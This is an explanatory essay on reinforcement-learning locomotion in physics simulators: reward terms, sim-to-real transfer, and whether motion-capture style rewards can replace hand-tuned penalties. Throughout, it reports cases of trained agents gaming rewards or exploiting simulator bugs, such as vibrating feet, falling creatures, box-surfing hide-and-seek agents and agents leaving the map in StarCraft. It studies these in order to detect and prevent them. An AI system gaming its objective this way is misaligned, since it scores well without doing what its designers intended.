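# Can rewards learned from recorded motion replace hand-designed reward terms without teaching robots to exploit the simulator?

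## Training robots in simulation: the background

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Most researchers who build learned controllers for walking robots train them in a physics simulator and then copy them to real robots. Two known weaknesses of this approach are that the reward covers only what the engineers wrote into it and that the simulated physics is only approximately right.

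In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with a reward based only on how well it matched a commanded velocity. The controller matched the velocity well by vibrating the robot's feet violently against the ground. This worked because of inaccuracies in the simulator, and the motion was too rough to try on the physical robot. Engineers usually prevent such behavior by adding a dozen or more terms to the reward, mostly penalties, and tuning the weight of each by hand. Escontrela and colleagues instead proposed learning a reward for natural movement from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd.

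### States, actions and rewards

The state of the robot and its surroundings at any moment includes the angles and speeds of the joints and the orientation and velocity of the trunk. The policy is the trained controller, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to an action. The simulator then computes the next state, and the reward function assigns the result a number. In the robot-dog experiment, the policy received joint angles, joint velocities, orientation and its own previous actions, and it output a target angle for every joint 30 times a second.

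Suppose the command is to walk forward at 1.0 metre per second without turning, and at this step the robot is moving forward at 0.8 metres per second and turning at 0.1 radians per second. The reward that Escontrela and colleagues used takes the exponential of minus each error, so a perfect match scores 1 and the score slides towards 0 as the error grows. With a weight of 1.0 on speed and 0.5 on turning (the weights these two terms carry in the hand-designed reward they used for comparison), the step earns

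1.0 × e^(−0.2) + 0.5 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.82 + 0.45 = 1.27

out of a possible 1.5. This is a task reward: it scores the job itself. Nothing in the sum depends on how the legs move, so a robot that trots along at 0.8 metres per second and one that shakes its way along at the same speed both get 1.27. An engineer who wants to discourage the shaking can subtract, for instance, 0.01 times the size of the change in the action since the previous step. Terms of that kind, which engineers write and weight to shape how the robot moves, are hand-designed terms.

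Training aims to maximize the discounted return, which is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Small changes in γ matter because a reward 100 steps in the future counts for 37 percent of its full value when γ is 0.99 but only 5 percent when γ is 0.97. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found that 0.97 helped for simple walking and 0.99 for imitating whole-body human motion.

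### Thousands of robots at once

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate that a policy needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which would take months of continuous operation on hardware. The robot would wear out its joints and fall constantly, and someone would have to stand by to pick it up. In a simulator, falls do no damage and no one has to pick the robot up.

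Simulators can also run many robots in parallel. The standard learning algorithms alternate between collecting experience with the current policy and updating the policy on that experience. Collecting experience used to be the slower step, because the physics ran on ordinary processors and the data then had to be moved to the graphics processor (GPU) that held the neural network. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran both steps on a single GPU and simulated thousands of robots at once. Their four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough terrain in twenty. Seo and colleagues have since trained humanoids, which are harder to train, in fifteen minutes on one consumer graphics card.

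The loop itself is simple. In mjlab, an open-source training framework that Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *mjlab*, describe, every step runs through a fixed sequence:

1. The policy's output goes to the simulated motors, and the physics advances through several short sub-steps.
2. The program checks whether the robot has fallen or run out of time.
3. It computes each reward term and adds them up with their weights.
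4. It puts any failed robot back in a starting pose, and from time to time it issues a new velocity command or gives the robot a push.
5. It computes the sensor readings on which the policy will base its next action.

Escontrela and colleagues ran 5,280 copies of this loop at once. Each copy contributed 24 steps, less than a second of simulated time, before each policy update. After 16 hours the robots had accumulated 4 billion steps, or about 4.2 years of simulated walking. This much searching makes the method work, but it also makes small errors in the physics matter. If a flaw in the simulator gives extra reward for some odd movement, thousands of robots trying random variations for years of simulated time have a good chance of finding it.

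### What a physics simulator computes

A typical simulator has three main routines, according to Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*. The rigid-body routine treats the robot as a set of stiff links connected by joints and applies Newton's laws to them. In compact form it solves

M a + b = u + Jᵀf

where a stands for the accelerations of the joints and trunk, M for the masses and inertias, b for gravity and the effects of rotation, u for the motor torques and f for the contact forces, which the matrix Jᵀ converts into their effect on each joint. The simulator multiplies the acceleration by a small time step and adds the result to the old velocity, which gives the new velocity. It then multiplies the new velocity by the time step, adds that to the old position to get the new one, and starts over.

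Collision detection finds the places where two shapes touch or overlap. The third routine, contact dynamics, calculates the forces there and is the least realistic of the three. Real contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and from microscopic bumps that stick, bend and interlock, which no computer can simulate at the scale of a robot. Contact models reproduce only the two effects that matter at large scale, which are that surfaces do not pass through each other and that sliding surfaces lose energy. A common way to keep a foot from passing through the floor is to require that either there is a gap between them and the force is zero, or the gap is zero and the floor may push on the foot.

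The full contact problem with friction is hard to solve, so many simulators solve an easier approximation. Beker and colleagues show that these approximations can make a sliding body lift slightly off the surface, or let a body creep when friction should hold it in place. Errors can also arise earlier, when the simulator generates contact points before calculating any forces. Their tutorial cites a comparison of eight methods for generating these points, in which none gave correct results in every test case. These errors matter for walking robots, which touch the ground several times a second and rely on those contacts to move.

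### From joint angles to torques

Motors produce torque, while the policy usually puts out angles. Between the two sits a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a simple feedback rule that behaves like a spring and a damper at each joint:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − current angle) − damping × joint speed

If the stiffness is 40 newton-metres per radian and the damping is 1, a target 0.1 radians ahead of the joint contributes 4 newton-metres of torque. If the joint is already moving towards the target at 1 radian per second, damping subtracts 1 newton-metre, so the controller commands 3. The policy's output is often an offset from a default standing posture, so an output of zero sets that posture as the target. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a study of transfer to several legged robots, uses this approach.

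A policy can set the target far past the joint's current position to get a large torque, even if the leg never reaches that target. If it flips the target at every decision, it can reverse the torque 30 times a second. The two gains, stiffness and damping, determine how hard the leg responds, so *Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of these gains, counts them as part of action-space design.

Real motors saturate, lag behind the command, and weaken at high speed, so they do not always deliver the torque the formula gives. Simulators can include some of these effects. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025), the documentation of a widely used training framework, lists several motor models: an ideal one that delivers the computed torque up to a cap, one that lowers the cap as the joint spins faster, one that delays commands, and one that replaces the formula with a neural network trained on measurements from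 the real motor. Many simulations still use something close to the ideal version. Bao and colleagues warn that leaving out the motor's lag tends to produce policies that are too aggressive or badly timed and become unstable on the robot.

### The sim-to-real gap and domain randomization

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on the physical robot. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) call this the performance gap and define it as the absolute difference between the policy's expected return in the two settings. They use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments. One gap can be small while the other is large. No simulator is exact, but a policy will still transfer if it does not depend on the parts the simulator gets wrong. Even a fairly accurate simulator can produce a policy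 that fails on hardware if the policy relies on one of the remaining errors.

The most common defence is domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy cannot depend on one setting. Escontrela and colleagues sampled friction coefficients between 0.35 and 1.65, added or removed up to a kilogram of body mass, raised or lowered the motor gains by up to 15 percent, and shoved the robot at random intervals. Researchers hope that real conditions fall within the range covered in training, so that the policy can handle them like any other variation.

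Bao and colleagues note that randomization requires more training data and tends to produce cautious behaviour, and that setting the ranges too wide can make the problem unsolvable. Engineers can also randomize only the properties they think to vary. If every version of the simulator treats the feet as perfectly rigid, a trick that depends on perfectly rigid feet works in all of them. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review of the evidence on transfer, describes 2018 work on a four-legged robot in which randomizing the dynamics was not enough, and the researchers first had to improve the motor model.

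### Motion capture and retargeting

Motion capture records the positions of points on a moving body over time. In *RoboMoCap* (Deshmukh, Tung and colleagues, 2026), each participant wears a suit with 53 reflective markers, and infrared cameras around the room track every marker in three dimensions 120 times a second. The dataset contains more than 200 hours of human movement, roughly 160,000 times as much as the German Shepherd recording, which consists of short clips of the dog pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot.

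A motion recording contains positions, from which software can calculate velocities. It does not contain the forces in the muscles or the torques a robot's motors would need. A policy that imitates the movement has to learn those torques by trial and error in the simulator.

A robot also cannot copy the positions directly, because its limbs have different lengths and its joints bend through different ranges. Retargeting adapts the animal's or person's movement to the robot's body. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method for humanoids in *Retargeting Matters*. The user pairs up body parts (left foot with left foot, torso with torso), and the software scales the recorded positions to the robot's proportions. For each frame, the software then uses inverse kinematics to search for the joint angles, within the robot's limits, that bring its feet, hands and trunk as close as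 possible to the scaled positions. This is harder than forward kinematics, which calculates where the foot ends up from the angles of the hip and knee. Escontrela and colleagues used inverse kinematics to turn the dog's movement into joint angles for the A1, and then computed velocities from the differences between frames.

The result can look right but be physically impossible. Feet may slide when they should be planted, or sink into the floor, and limbs may pass through each other. Araújo and colleagues trained policies to imitate 21 retargeted human motions and found that most were learnable, but that such errors made the policies noticeably less robust, especially on fast or long sequences. Some methods add safeguards. *Walk Like Dogs* (2025), which also starts from recordings of dogs, forbids slipping and ground penetration during inverse kinematics, then uses a model of the robot's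 dynamics to make the motion feasible. The reference motion, from which an imitation reward is derived, is therefore partly a recording and partly the output of software, and it includes that software's mistakes.

### The question in two parts

With reference motion, the engineer's task changes from designing a reward by hand to defining or learning a measure of how similar the policy's behaviour is to the demonstrations (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025, *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*). A style reward is one such learned measure. It rewards the policy for moving like the reference data in general, without requiring it to follow any particular clip.

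Can a style reward replace the hand-designed terms? Those terms do various jobs, from smoothing the motion to protecting the motors, and a recording of a dog may carry information about only some of them. Does a style reward also keep the policy from exploiting the simulator, that is, from earning reward through behaviour that succeeds only because the simulated physics is wrong? The answers could differ. A learned reward might save engineers weeks of tuning but still allow an exploit that looks natural, or it might stop the feet from vibrating while engineers still need half of their old penalties for other reasons.

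## What counts as exploiting a simulator

A robot exploits a simulator when it gains simulated reward through behaviour that succeeds only because the simulator misrepresents the real world. An engineer can test for this by correcting the error, running the same behaviour again and checking whether it still earns the reward. If the robot covers just as much ground after the engineer fixes the contact model, its gait did not depend on the flaw, however odd it looks.

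"Gaining" means that the error raises the score of one behaviour above its alternatives, so that training selects that behaviour. An error alone does not count as exploitation, because no simulator is exact.

### Reward hacking, modelling error and ugly gaits

Reward hacking is scoring well on the specified reward while doing badly on what the designer wanted, and it can happen even when the simulated physics is accurate. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' own accounts, reports that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. A real tower also picks up speed when it falls, so a better simulator would not have prevented this. Sims had to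 let each creature settle before the scoring started.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also separates flawed objectives from flawed environments, but draws the line in a different place. Its environment cases include a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips after researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when the torso dropped too low, though that movement doesn't obviously require wrong physics. The paper also classifies some cases by how researchers fixed them. When agents in the game StarCraft II learned to leave the area where they had control, the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues count this as an environment weakness because the researchers changed the boundary, and say they would have called it reward hacking if the researchers had added a penalty. Classifying by cause is cleaner, because robot engineers often suppress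 simulator exploits with penalties, and classifying by repair would label those exploits reward hacking.

Modelling errors can inflate a policy's score even if the policy was not selected to exploit them. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared robot-arm policies in simulation and on hardware, and every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. On tasks with a bin, much of the trouble on the real robot arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and moved more easily. A heavy bin helps any policy, including one that never trained in the simulator. Errors can also reduce a policy's reward. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated can that jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within one physics step without the robot touching it, which turned a correct placement into a failure.

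A gait's appearance is a poor guide to whether it exploits the simulator. In *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2018) trained a simulated two-legged walker from several random starting points. Some runs produced normal running, some hopping on both legs, and some running with one leg dragging the other. Dragging a leg is ugly and probably wasteful, but it is possible on a real floor. A smooth trot that needs more grip than the real floor offers would be an exploit, and nobody would spot it by eye.

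### Cases near the boundary

Whether a damaging movement counts as exploiting the simulator depends partly on how long an episode lasts. Suppose a policy slams a robot's foot down hard enough to break a real gearbox. If the motor could never deliver the torque, the movement is possible only in simulation and the policy is exploiting the simulator. The policy is also exploiting the simulator if the motor could deliver the torque but the gears would break two seconds into a 20-second episode, because it then collects 18 seconds of reward that no real robot could earn. But if the gears would last for a month of such episodes, the simulated score is accurate. The policy is then hacking a reward with no term for wear, and the natural fix is to penalize impact or torque.

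Many exploits are also partial. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) optimized the gait of a small four-legged robot in simulation. Over ten runs, the best gait covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds in the simulator and 411 millimetres on the robot. Some of this shortfall is ordinary error that would have affected any gait. To estimate roughly how much optimization added, one can measure the shortfall for gaits that were not optimized in that simulator and subtract it from the shortfall for the optimized gaits.

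Some simulators have no physical counterpart, so exploitation has to be judged against the physics the designers meant to model. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek, and the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation that the agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. Surfing counts as exploitation by this standard, as does another behavior from the same work, in which hiders pushed ramps through the walls of the play area.

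The simulator can even be a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside such a model of the game Doom and found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs, which doesn't work in the real game. The agent had reached states where the network's predictions were wrong, so the exploit didn't depend on a bug that someone had written into the physics.

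### Where simulators are wrong and what a search can gain

A robot can exploit a simulator through penetration, the overlap of two bodies in contact. Abuelsamen (2026) explains in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey that covers simulators used to train robot hands, that any approach speed left at the end of a time step can produce an overlap of about that speed times the step. At 1 metre per second and a step of 5 milliseconds, a foot sinks about 5 millimetres into the floor. If the engine then pushes the two bodies apart, the push can do work that no motor supplied.

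Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots that exploited the simulator. To save computation, the simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells. Their lowest cells passed into the ground between steps, the correcting force threw them upward, and the robots vibrated across the floor. Cheney's group responded by increasing the damping at ground contact, raising the minimum body size and changing how the time step was calculated.

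Errors in simulated friction can also be exploited, though the gains are subtler. In the standard model, a contact can resist sliding up to a limit that is proportional to the load and the same in every direction. One common approximation replaces this circular limit with a polygon. According to *CLASH* (2026), a paper on correcting simulated collisions with real data, the friction force may then not line up with the direction of sliding. Other engines keep the circle but let a sliding contact carry force across a small gap. Abuelsamen gives the gap as the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed, so a foot that slides at 1 metre per second with a coefficient of 0.8 and a 5-millisecond step can support weight from 4 millimetres above the ground. A search could favour gaits that push in directions where friction is misaligned, or that skim the floor.

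Some evidence suggests that such errors matter little for walking. Abuelsamen reports a test from *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), which compares the main contact models and solvers. In that test, the choice of solver "hardly affects" how a quadruped's body tracks its velocity on flat ground. The solvers diverged only on rough, slippery terrain. This is reassuring about the gaits tested, but a search over millions of gaits might still find one on which the solvers disagree.

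Time stepping alone can add energy to a simulation. The simplest method, explicit Euler, updates the position with the old velocity, while the common variant uses the new one. When a body part swings like a mass on a spring, explicit Euler multiplies its energy by 1 + (2πf·Δt)² at every step, where f is the frequency and Δt the step length. With a step of 10 milliseconds, a 1-hertz swing gains 0.4 percent per step and a 10-hertz twitch gains 39 percent. Sims's first simulator used a simple Euler method, and Lehman and colleagues report that some of his swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. His jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code that let them launch themselves into the air by knocking two corners of their own bodies together.

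Motor limits and delays matter because an ideal motor makes very fast movements easy. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a controller for a soft robotic fish whose single motor bends the tail. Their fluid model ignores the wake and makes thrust proportional to the square of the tail's speed, roughly (A × 2πf)² for a stroke of amplitude A and frequency f. A 20-degree stroke at 1 hertz therefore produces the same thrust as a 2-degree flutter at 10 hertz. A policy that commanded the motor directly learned the flutter. Capping the motor's speed did not help, because both strokes have the same peak speed, and smoothing the commands raised the frequency further.

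The simulated motor did not limit the flutter, because it followed commands almost rigidly and without delay. When the team later measured the real motor, it responded far more weakly and about 14 milliseconds late. That delay shifts a 1-hertz stroke by 5 degrees of its cycle and a 10-hertz flutter by 50 degrees. Maloney and colleagues expected the flutter not to work on the real fish, though they qualified that prediction.

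### Why simulated scores run high

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general reason to expect inflated scores. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of a policy θ in a simulator with physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction. Nobody knows the true values, so treat ξ as a random draw from a distribution. A policy's overall score is J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)], its average over the whole distribution. Training sees only n sampled simulators and maximizes the average over those:

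Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) × [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)]

The simulation optimization bias is the expected best score on the sample minus the best overall score:

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

The bias cannot be negative. For any fixed policy θ′, the best policy on a set of sampled simulators scores at least as well as θ′ on that set, so max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ′). Averaging both sides over all possible samples turns the right-hand side into J(θ′), because a fixed policy's sample score equals, on average, its score on the full distribution. Hence E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ J(θ′) for every θ′, including the policy with the highest score on the full distribution. The policy that training picks can do no better than that one on the full distribution, so its sample score is too high, on average, by at least the bias.

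A small example shows the size this can reach. Suppose friction is either high or low with equal probability, and only three policies exist:

| Policy | Return, high friction | Return, low friction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lunging | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Shuffling | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |

With one sampled simulator, training selects lunging if friction is high, for a score of 10, or shuffling if it is low, for a score of 8. The expected training score is therefore 9. The best overall score is 6, so the bias is 3. The selected policies average only 4.75 overall. With two sampled simulators, both have high friction a quarter of the time, giving a score of 10, and both have low friction a quarter of the time, giving 8. The other half of the time there is one of each, and the careful policy scores highest with 6. This lowers the expected training score to 7.5 and the bias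 to 1.5. With three sampled simulators, the bias falls to 1.

Muratore and colleagues prove that more samples never increase the bias. They also ran hardware trials on a ball-balancing plate and a cart with a pole. Policies trained on a single nominal simulator had solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they failed in all but two trials on the plate and in every trial on the cart. Policies trained on randomized simulators mostly transferred.

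The result covers only errors in the sampled parameters. A fourth policy, fluttering, would score 12 at either friction if it relied on the ideal motor that every simulator in the family has. The expected best score and the best overall score would then both be 12, so the bias would be zero for any number of samples, even though fluttering would score 1 on a real robot. Muratore and colleagues turned their analysis into a stopping rule, which compares a policy with others trained on fresh samples and ends training when the estimated shortfall is small enough. Fluttering would pass because the comparison policies would flutter too. Their guarantee applies to a new setting drawn from the same distribution, which does not include a real motor.

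### How researchers detect exploits

A common first check is to run the policy in a second simulator. Yu and colleagues trained policies in the DART physics engine and tested them in MuJoCo, whose contact solver behaves differently. Some tests also added delay. When they randomized only two physical parameters during training, none of the four methods they compared transferred successfully to a one-legged hopper in MuJoCo. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained policies inside neural-network simulators of a four-legged robot and ran them in a hand-built MuJoCo model. Eighteen fine-tuned copies of a published network all predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Policies therefore need to be tested outside the simulator they were trained in, even when that simulator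 predicts motion accurately.

A second simulator cannot reveal an error that both share, such as motors without delay. Simulators with different names may also have similar physics. Abuelsamen points out that an experiment reported under the name Isaac Lab may run on either of two physics engines with different contact errors, one of them a version of MuJoCo. A policy may also fail in the second simulator because of a mismatched setting, whether or not it exploited the first. For example, *SKooP* (2026), a study of legged locomotion, notes that its training simulator sets the rotational inertia of the motors to zero by default and that this causes failure in MuJoCo.

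Hardware tests give the most direct evidence, especially when they reverse a ranking from simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024), robot-soccer policies from a crude simulator did better in simulation than policies from a detailed one, but worse on the physical robots. However, a drop in performance on hardware does not identify its cause, as the light plastic bin shows, and trials are usually few and noisy. In the gait experiment by Mouret and colleagues, the standard deviation of the real distance was 425 millimetres, larger than the average. Engineers also keep the most violent policies off their robots, so the policies most likely to be exploits often go untested on hardware, as with the A1's vibrating feet.

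Measurements inside the simulator are cheaper and safer. A motor's work in one time step is its torque times the joint speed times the length of the step. If the robot's kinetic and potential energy rises by 10 joules while the motors do 6 joules of work, and nothing else pushes the robot, the simulator has added at least 4 joules. This check would catch Cheney's vibrating robots. It could miss a motor that responds too quickly, because the energy can still balance. Comparing torque and speed with the real motor's limits helps in that case, if someone has measured those limits. Contact force and penetration depth can reveal hard impacts and bad contacts, but Abuelsamen found that only two of the engines in the survey have a penetration depth in their own papers.

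The measurement may also be faulty. Lehman and colleagues describe Robert Feldt's 1997 attempt to evolve a controller that brakes aircraft on a carrier deck. The evolved controllers produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the program recorded zero. A monitor that read the simulator's force value would therefore have missed the problem.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* introduces the method closest to the definition. Its tool records every physics step and flags objects that move faster than gravity or the robot's contact can explain. It then replays the episode exactly and repeats it with one simulation parameter changed to see whether the outcome changes. The tool audits finished benchmark runs and can only vary what the simulator already represents.

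### Searching only where the simulator is accurate

Mouret and colleagues tried to keep the search away from exploits instead of catching them afterwards. Their robot's gait depended on only two numbers, so they could map almost everything it might do with 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one apparently had a single important peak. But some gaits worked well in both, which suggested that the simulator was accurate for part of the range and badly wrong elsewhere.

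They then looked for a way to find the accurate part without thousands of real trials. A transferability function scores how closely each gait's simulated behaviour matches its real behaviour. The algorithm estimates this function from about ten trials on the robot. For gaits it has not tried on the robot, it predicts the mismatch from the distance covered, average body height and final heading in simulation. The search maximizes simulated distance and estimated transferability together. Every 20 generations, it tests the most unusual gait in the population on the robot and updates the estimate. Predicting where a simulator fails can be much easier than building a better one, because a simple rule such as "very fast oscillations do not transfer" may be enough.

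*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), a later use of the idea, reports that this robot covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. This sacrifices some performance, since the best possible gaits covered about 1.5 metres in either setting. Two gait parameters are also a very small search space. A neural-network policy has many thousands of parameters and far more ways to move, so we would learn much less about it from ten trials.

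Maloney and colleagues use a stricter version of the same principle. Their policy chooses the amplitude, offset and frequency of a rhythmic tail stroke, but the frequency cannot exceed the range in which they had fitted the fluid model to the real fish, so the policy cannot produce the flutter. With no further tuning, the fish came within 5 centimetres of a stationary target in 11 of 22 attempts in an outdoor pool. *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators* (2019) had earlier given a walking robot a preset rhythm to build on, partly to avoid what it calls "the corner cases of a simulator", but its policy could override the rhythm. A style reward also narrows the search, by favouring movement that resembles recorded animals, but unlike a transferability score or the fish's frequency limit, it is not based on measuring where the simulator is accurate.

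## What hand-designed reward terms do

Engineers add hand-designed terms by trial and error. They train a policy, watch what it does, add a term that penalizes the bad movement, and train again. After enough rounds, the reward becomes a long list of terms. The list that Escontrela and colleagues compared with their style reward has 15. Two make up the task reward, and the other 13 are hand-designed, with 12 penalties and one bonus.

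They attribute this reward to Rudin and colleagues, whose paper has a shorter version with nine terms. All seven of the shorter version's hand-designed terms reappear in some form among the 13. The six additions penalize a tilted body, a fall, joint angles past the lower or upper limit, torques past the motor's limit, and hard contacts. The weights also differ. Relative to the speed term, the collision penalty has 1,000 times as much weight in the longer version.

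### What the 13 terms do, and what a recording could replace

Some of the terms protect the hardware, some keep the motion smooth, and some prescribe a posture or gait. The last column of this table gives an estimate of whether a recording of a moving animal could contain the same information as each term.

| Kind | What the term measures | Weight | In a recording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Size of the motor torques | −0.00001 | No |
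| Hardware | Torque beyond the motor's limit | −0.0002 | No |
| Hardware | Joint angle below its lower limit | −10 | Through retargeting |
| Hardware | Joint angle above its upper limit | −10 | Through retargeting |
| Hardware | Contact force above a set maximum | −1 | No |
| Smoothness | Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | Mostly |
| Smoothness | Change in the action since the last step | −0.01 | Partly |
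| Posture or gait | Vertical speed of the trunk, squared | −2 | Yes |
| Posture or gait | Speed of rolling and pitching | −0.05 | Yes |
| Posture or gait | Tilt of the trunk | −0.01 | Yes |
| Posture or gait | Contacts by body parts other than the feet | −1 | Yes |
| Posture or gait | A fall that ends the episode | −0.5 | Partly |
| Posture or gait | Time each swinging foot spends in the air | +1 | Yes |

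(The published formulas for the four limit terms seem to have "min" and "max" the wrong way round, because as printed they act on values inside the limits. The table gives the evident meaning.)

Hardware terms keep the policy from breaking the robot or commanding more torque than the motors can deliver. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, a 2022 paper on a small four-legged robot, describes the kind of damage these terms are meant to prevent. With a policy that could not see the terrain, the robot got down the stairs in every trial by falling onto each step and then steadying itself, but its rear right leg came off at the hip during the trials.

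A motion recording contains no forces, so it cannot replace the torque and contact-force terms. A foot can land at the same speed on a stiff leg or a yielding one, and the difference in impact may be over before the next recorded frame. A policy that stays close to the retargeted motion also stays within the joint limits, but those limits come from the robot's specifications, not from the recording. Engineers can also build joint and torque limits into the simulated robot. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), which trains robots from reference motion, points out that this does not work for the forces between foot and ground.

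Smoothness terms discourage trembling. Recorded motion can do the same for visible trembling, since software can calculate joint accelerations from the recorded positions, and dogs do not vibrate their feet. But the policy's actions are target angles, which have no equivalent in a recording. Suppose the joint controller described earlier has a stiffness of 40 and a damping of 1, and the policy switches the target between 0.1 radians ahead of the joint and 0.1 radians behind it at every decision, 30 times a second. The torque then flips between about plus and minus 4 newton-metres. If the limb has a rotational inertia of 0.1 kilogram square metres, the target jumps by 11 degrees each time while the joint swings through less than one. This puts heavy strain on the motor and gears but hardly shows in the joint angles, though it shows somewhat more in the joint speeds.

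Recorded motion best replaces the posture and gait terms, because it directly shows how level the trunk stays, how much it bounces, how long each foot is in the air and which body parts touch the ground. Several of these terms express a preference more than a physical requirement. Rudin and colleagues say they added the bonus for longer steps because it makes the walk "more visually appealing". Recordings have gaps, though. A dog filmed on flat ground keeps its trunk level, which is wrong for a robot on a ramp. A recording without falls can show that a fallen pose is unusual, but not how harmful a fall is.

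None of the 13 terms refers to a particular error in the simulator. They discourage the A1's foot vibration because the large torques, abrupt actions and hard contacts it needs all reduce the reward. A smooth gait that needs more grip than the real floor offers would not be specifically penalized. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) uses a reward with five bonuses and nine penalties for a four-legged robot. One of the penalties is for feet that slide on the ground, but it would not help here because the foot does not slide in a simulator with too much friction.

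### Why tuning takes so long

Rudin and colleagues' policies always learned to trot, but often dragged a leg or carried the body far too high or too low. The researchers had to adjust the reward weights before they could use a policy on the robot. There is no standard procedure for this adjustment. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods for automating it.

Trying every combination of three values for each of 13 weights would take 3¹³ training runs, or about 1.6 million. At 20 minutes per run, that is about 60 years on one graphics card. Engineers therefore change a few weights at a time, but the best value of one weight depends on the others.

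Suppose the command is to walk forward at 1 metre per second without turning, and the policy can walk at that speed, walk at half that speed, or stand still. Under the task reward from the robot-dog experiment, a robot that stands still earns 0.5 for not turning and e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 for speed, a total of about 0.87 per step. Perfect walking earns 1.5. The example also includes the penalty on action changes, and assumes that the change has size 2 at full speed, 1 at half speed and 0 at rest.

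| Weight of the penalty | Full speed | Half speed | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.48 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The best policy walks at full speed at a weight of 0.3 and stands still at 0.4, and half speed is never the best choice. An engineer who raises the weight in small steps would see little warning before the robot stops walking, and could easily blame another part of the setup.

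Designers have changed reward terms to stop simulated agents from standing still or waiting. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions to a competition in which teams trained a simulated human skeleton to walk. One team's agents stood still because the original reward hardly penalized it. The team multiplied that penalty by eight, with a cap, so that standing scored slightly below zero while walking at the right speed still scored 10. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the robot had a fixed time to reach a target and received larger penalties while walking. It learned to wait and then sprint at the last moment, so the researchers added a penalty for waiting far from the target.

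If the penalties push the total reward below zero, a policy can also score higher by falling over, because the fall ends the episode before more negative reward accumulates. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which uses a reward with 23 terms, sets negative totals to zero before adding a bonus for staying alive.

The right reward weights also depend on the robot. Rudin and colleagues could reuse their reward for a similar robot and for one carrying an arm. For the Unitree A1, which has a quarter of the mass, they had to reduce the torque penalties, and for the two-legged Cassie they had to add a reward for standing on one foot. The weights differ far more in *Bridging the Gap* (2026), where the torque penalty weight for three small four-legged robots is over 1,000 times the one for the knees and ankles of the G1 humanoid. This is partly because the penalty squares the torque, so a robot that needs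 ten times the torque gets a hundred times the penalty at the same penalty weight.

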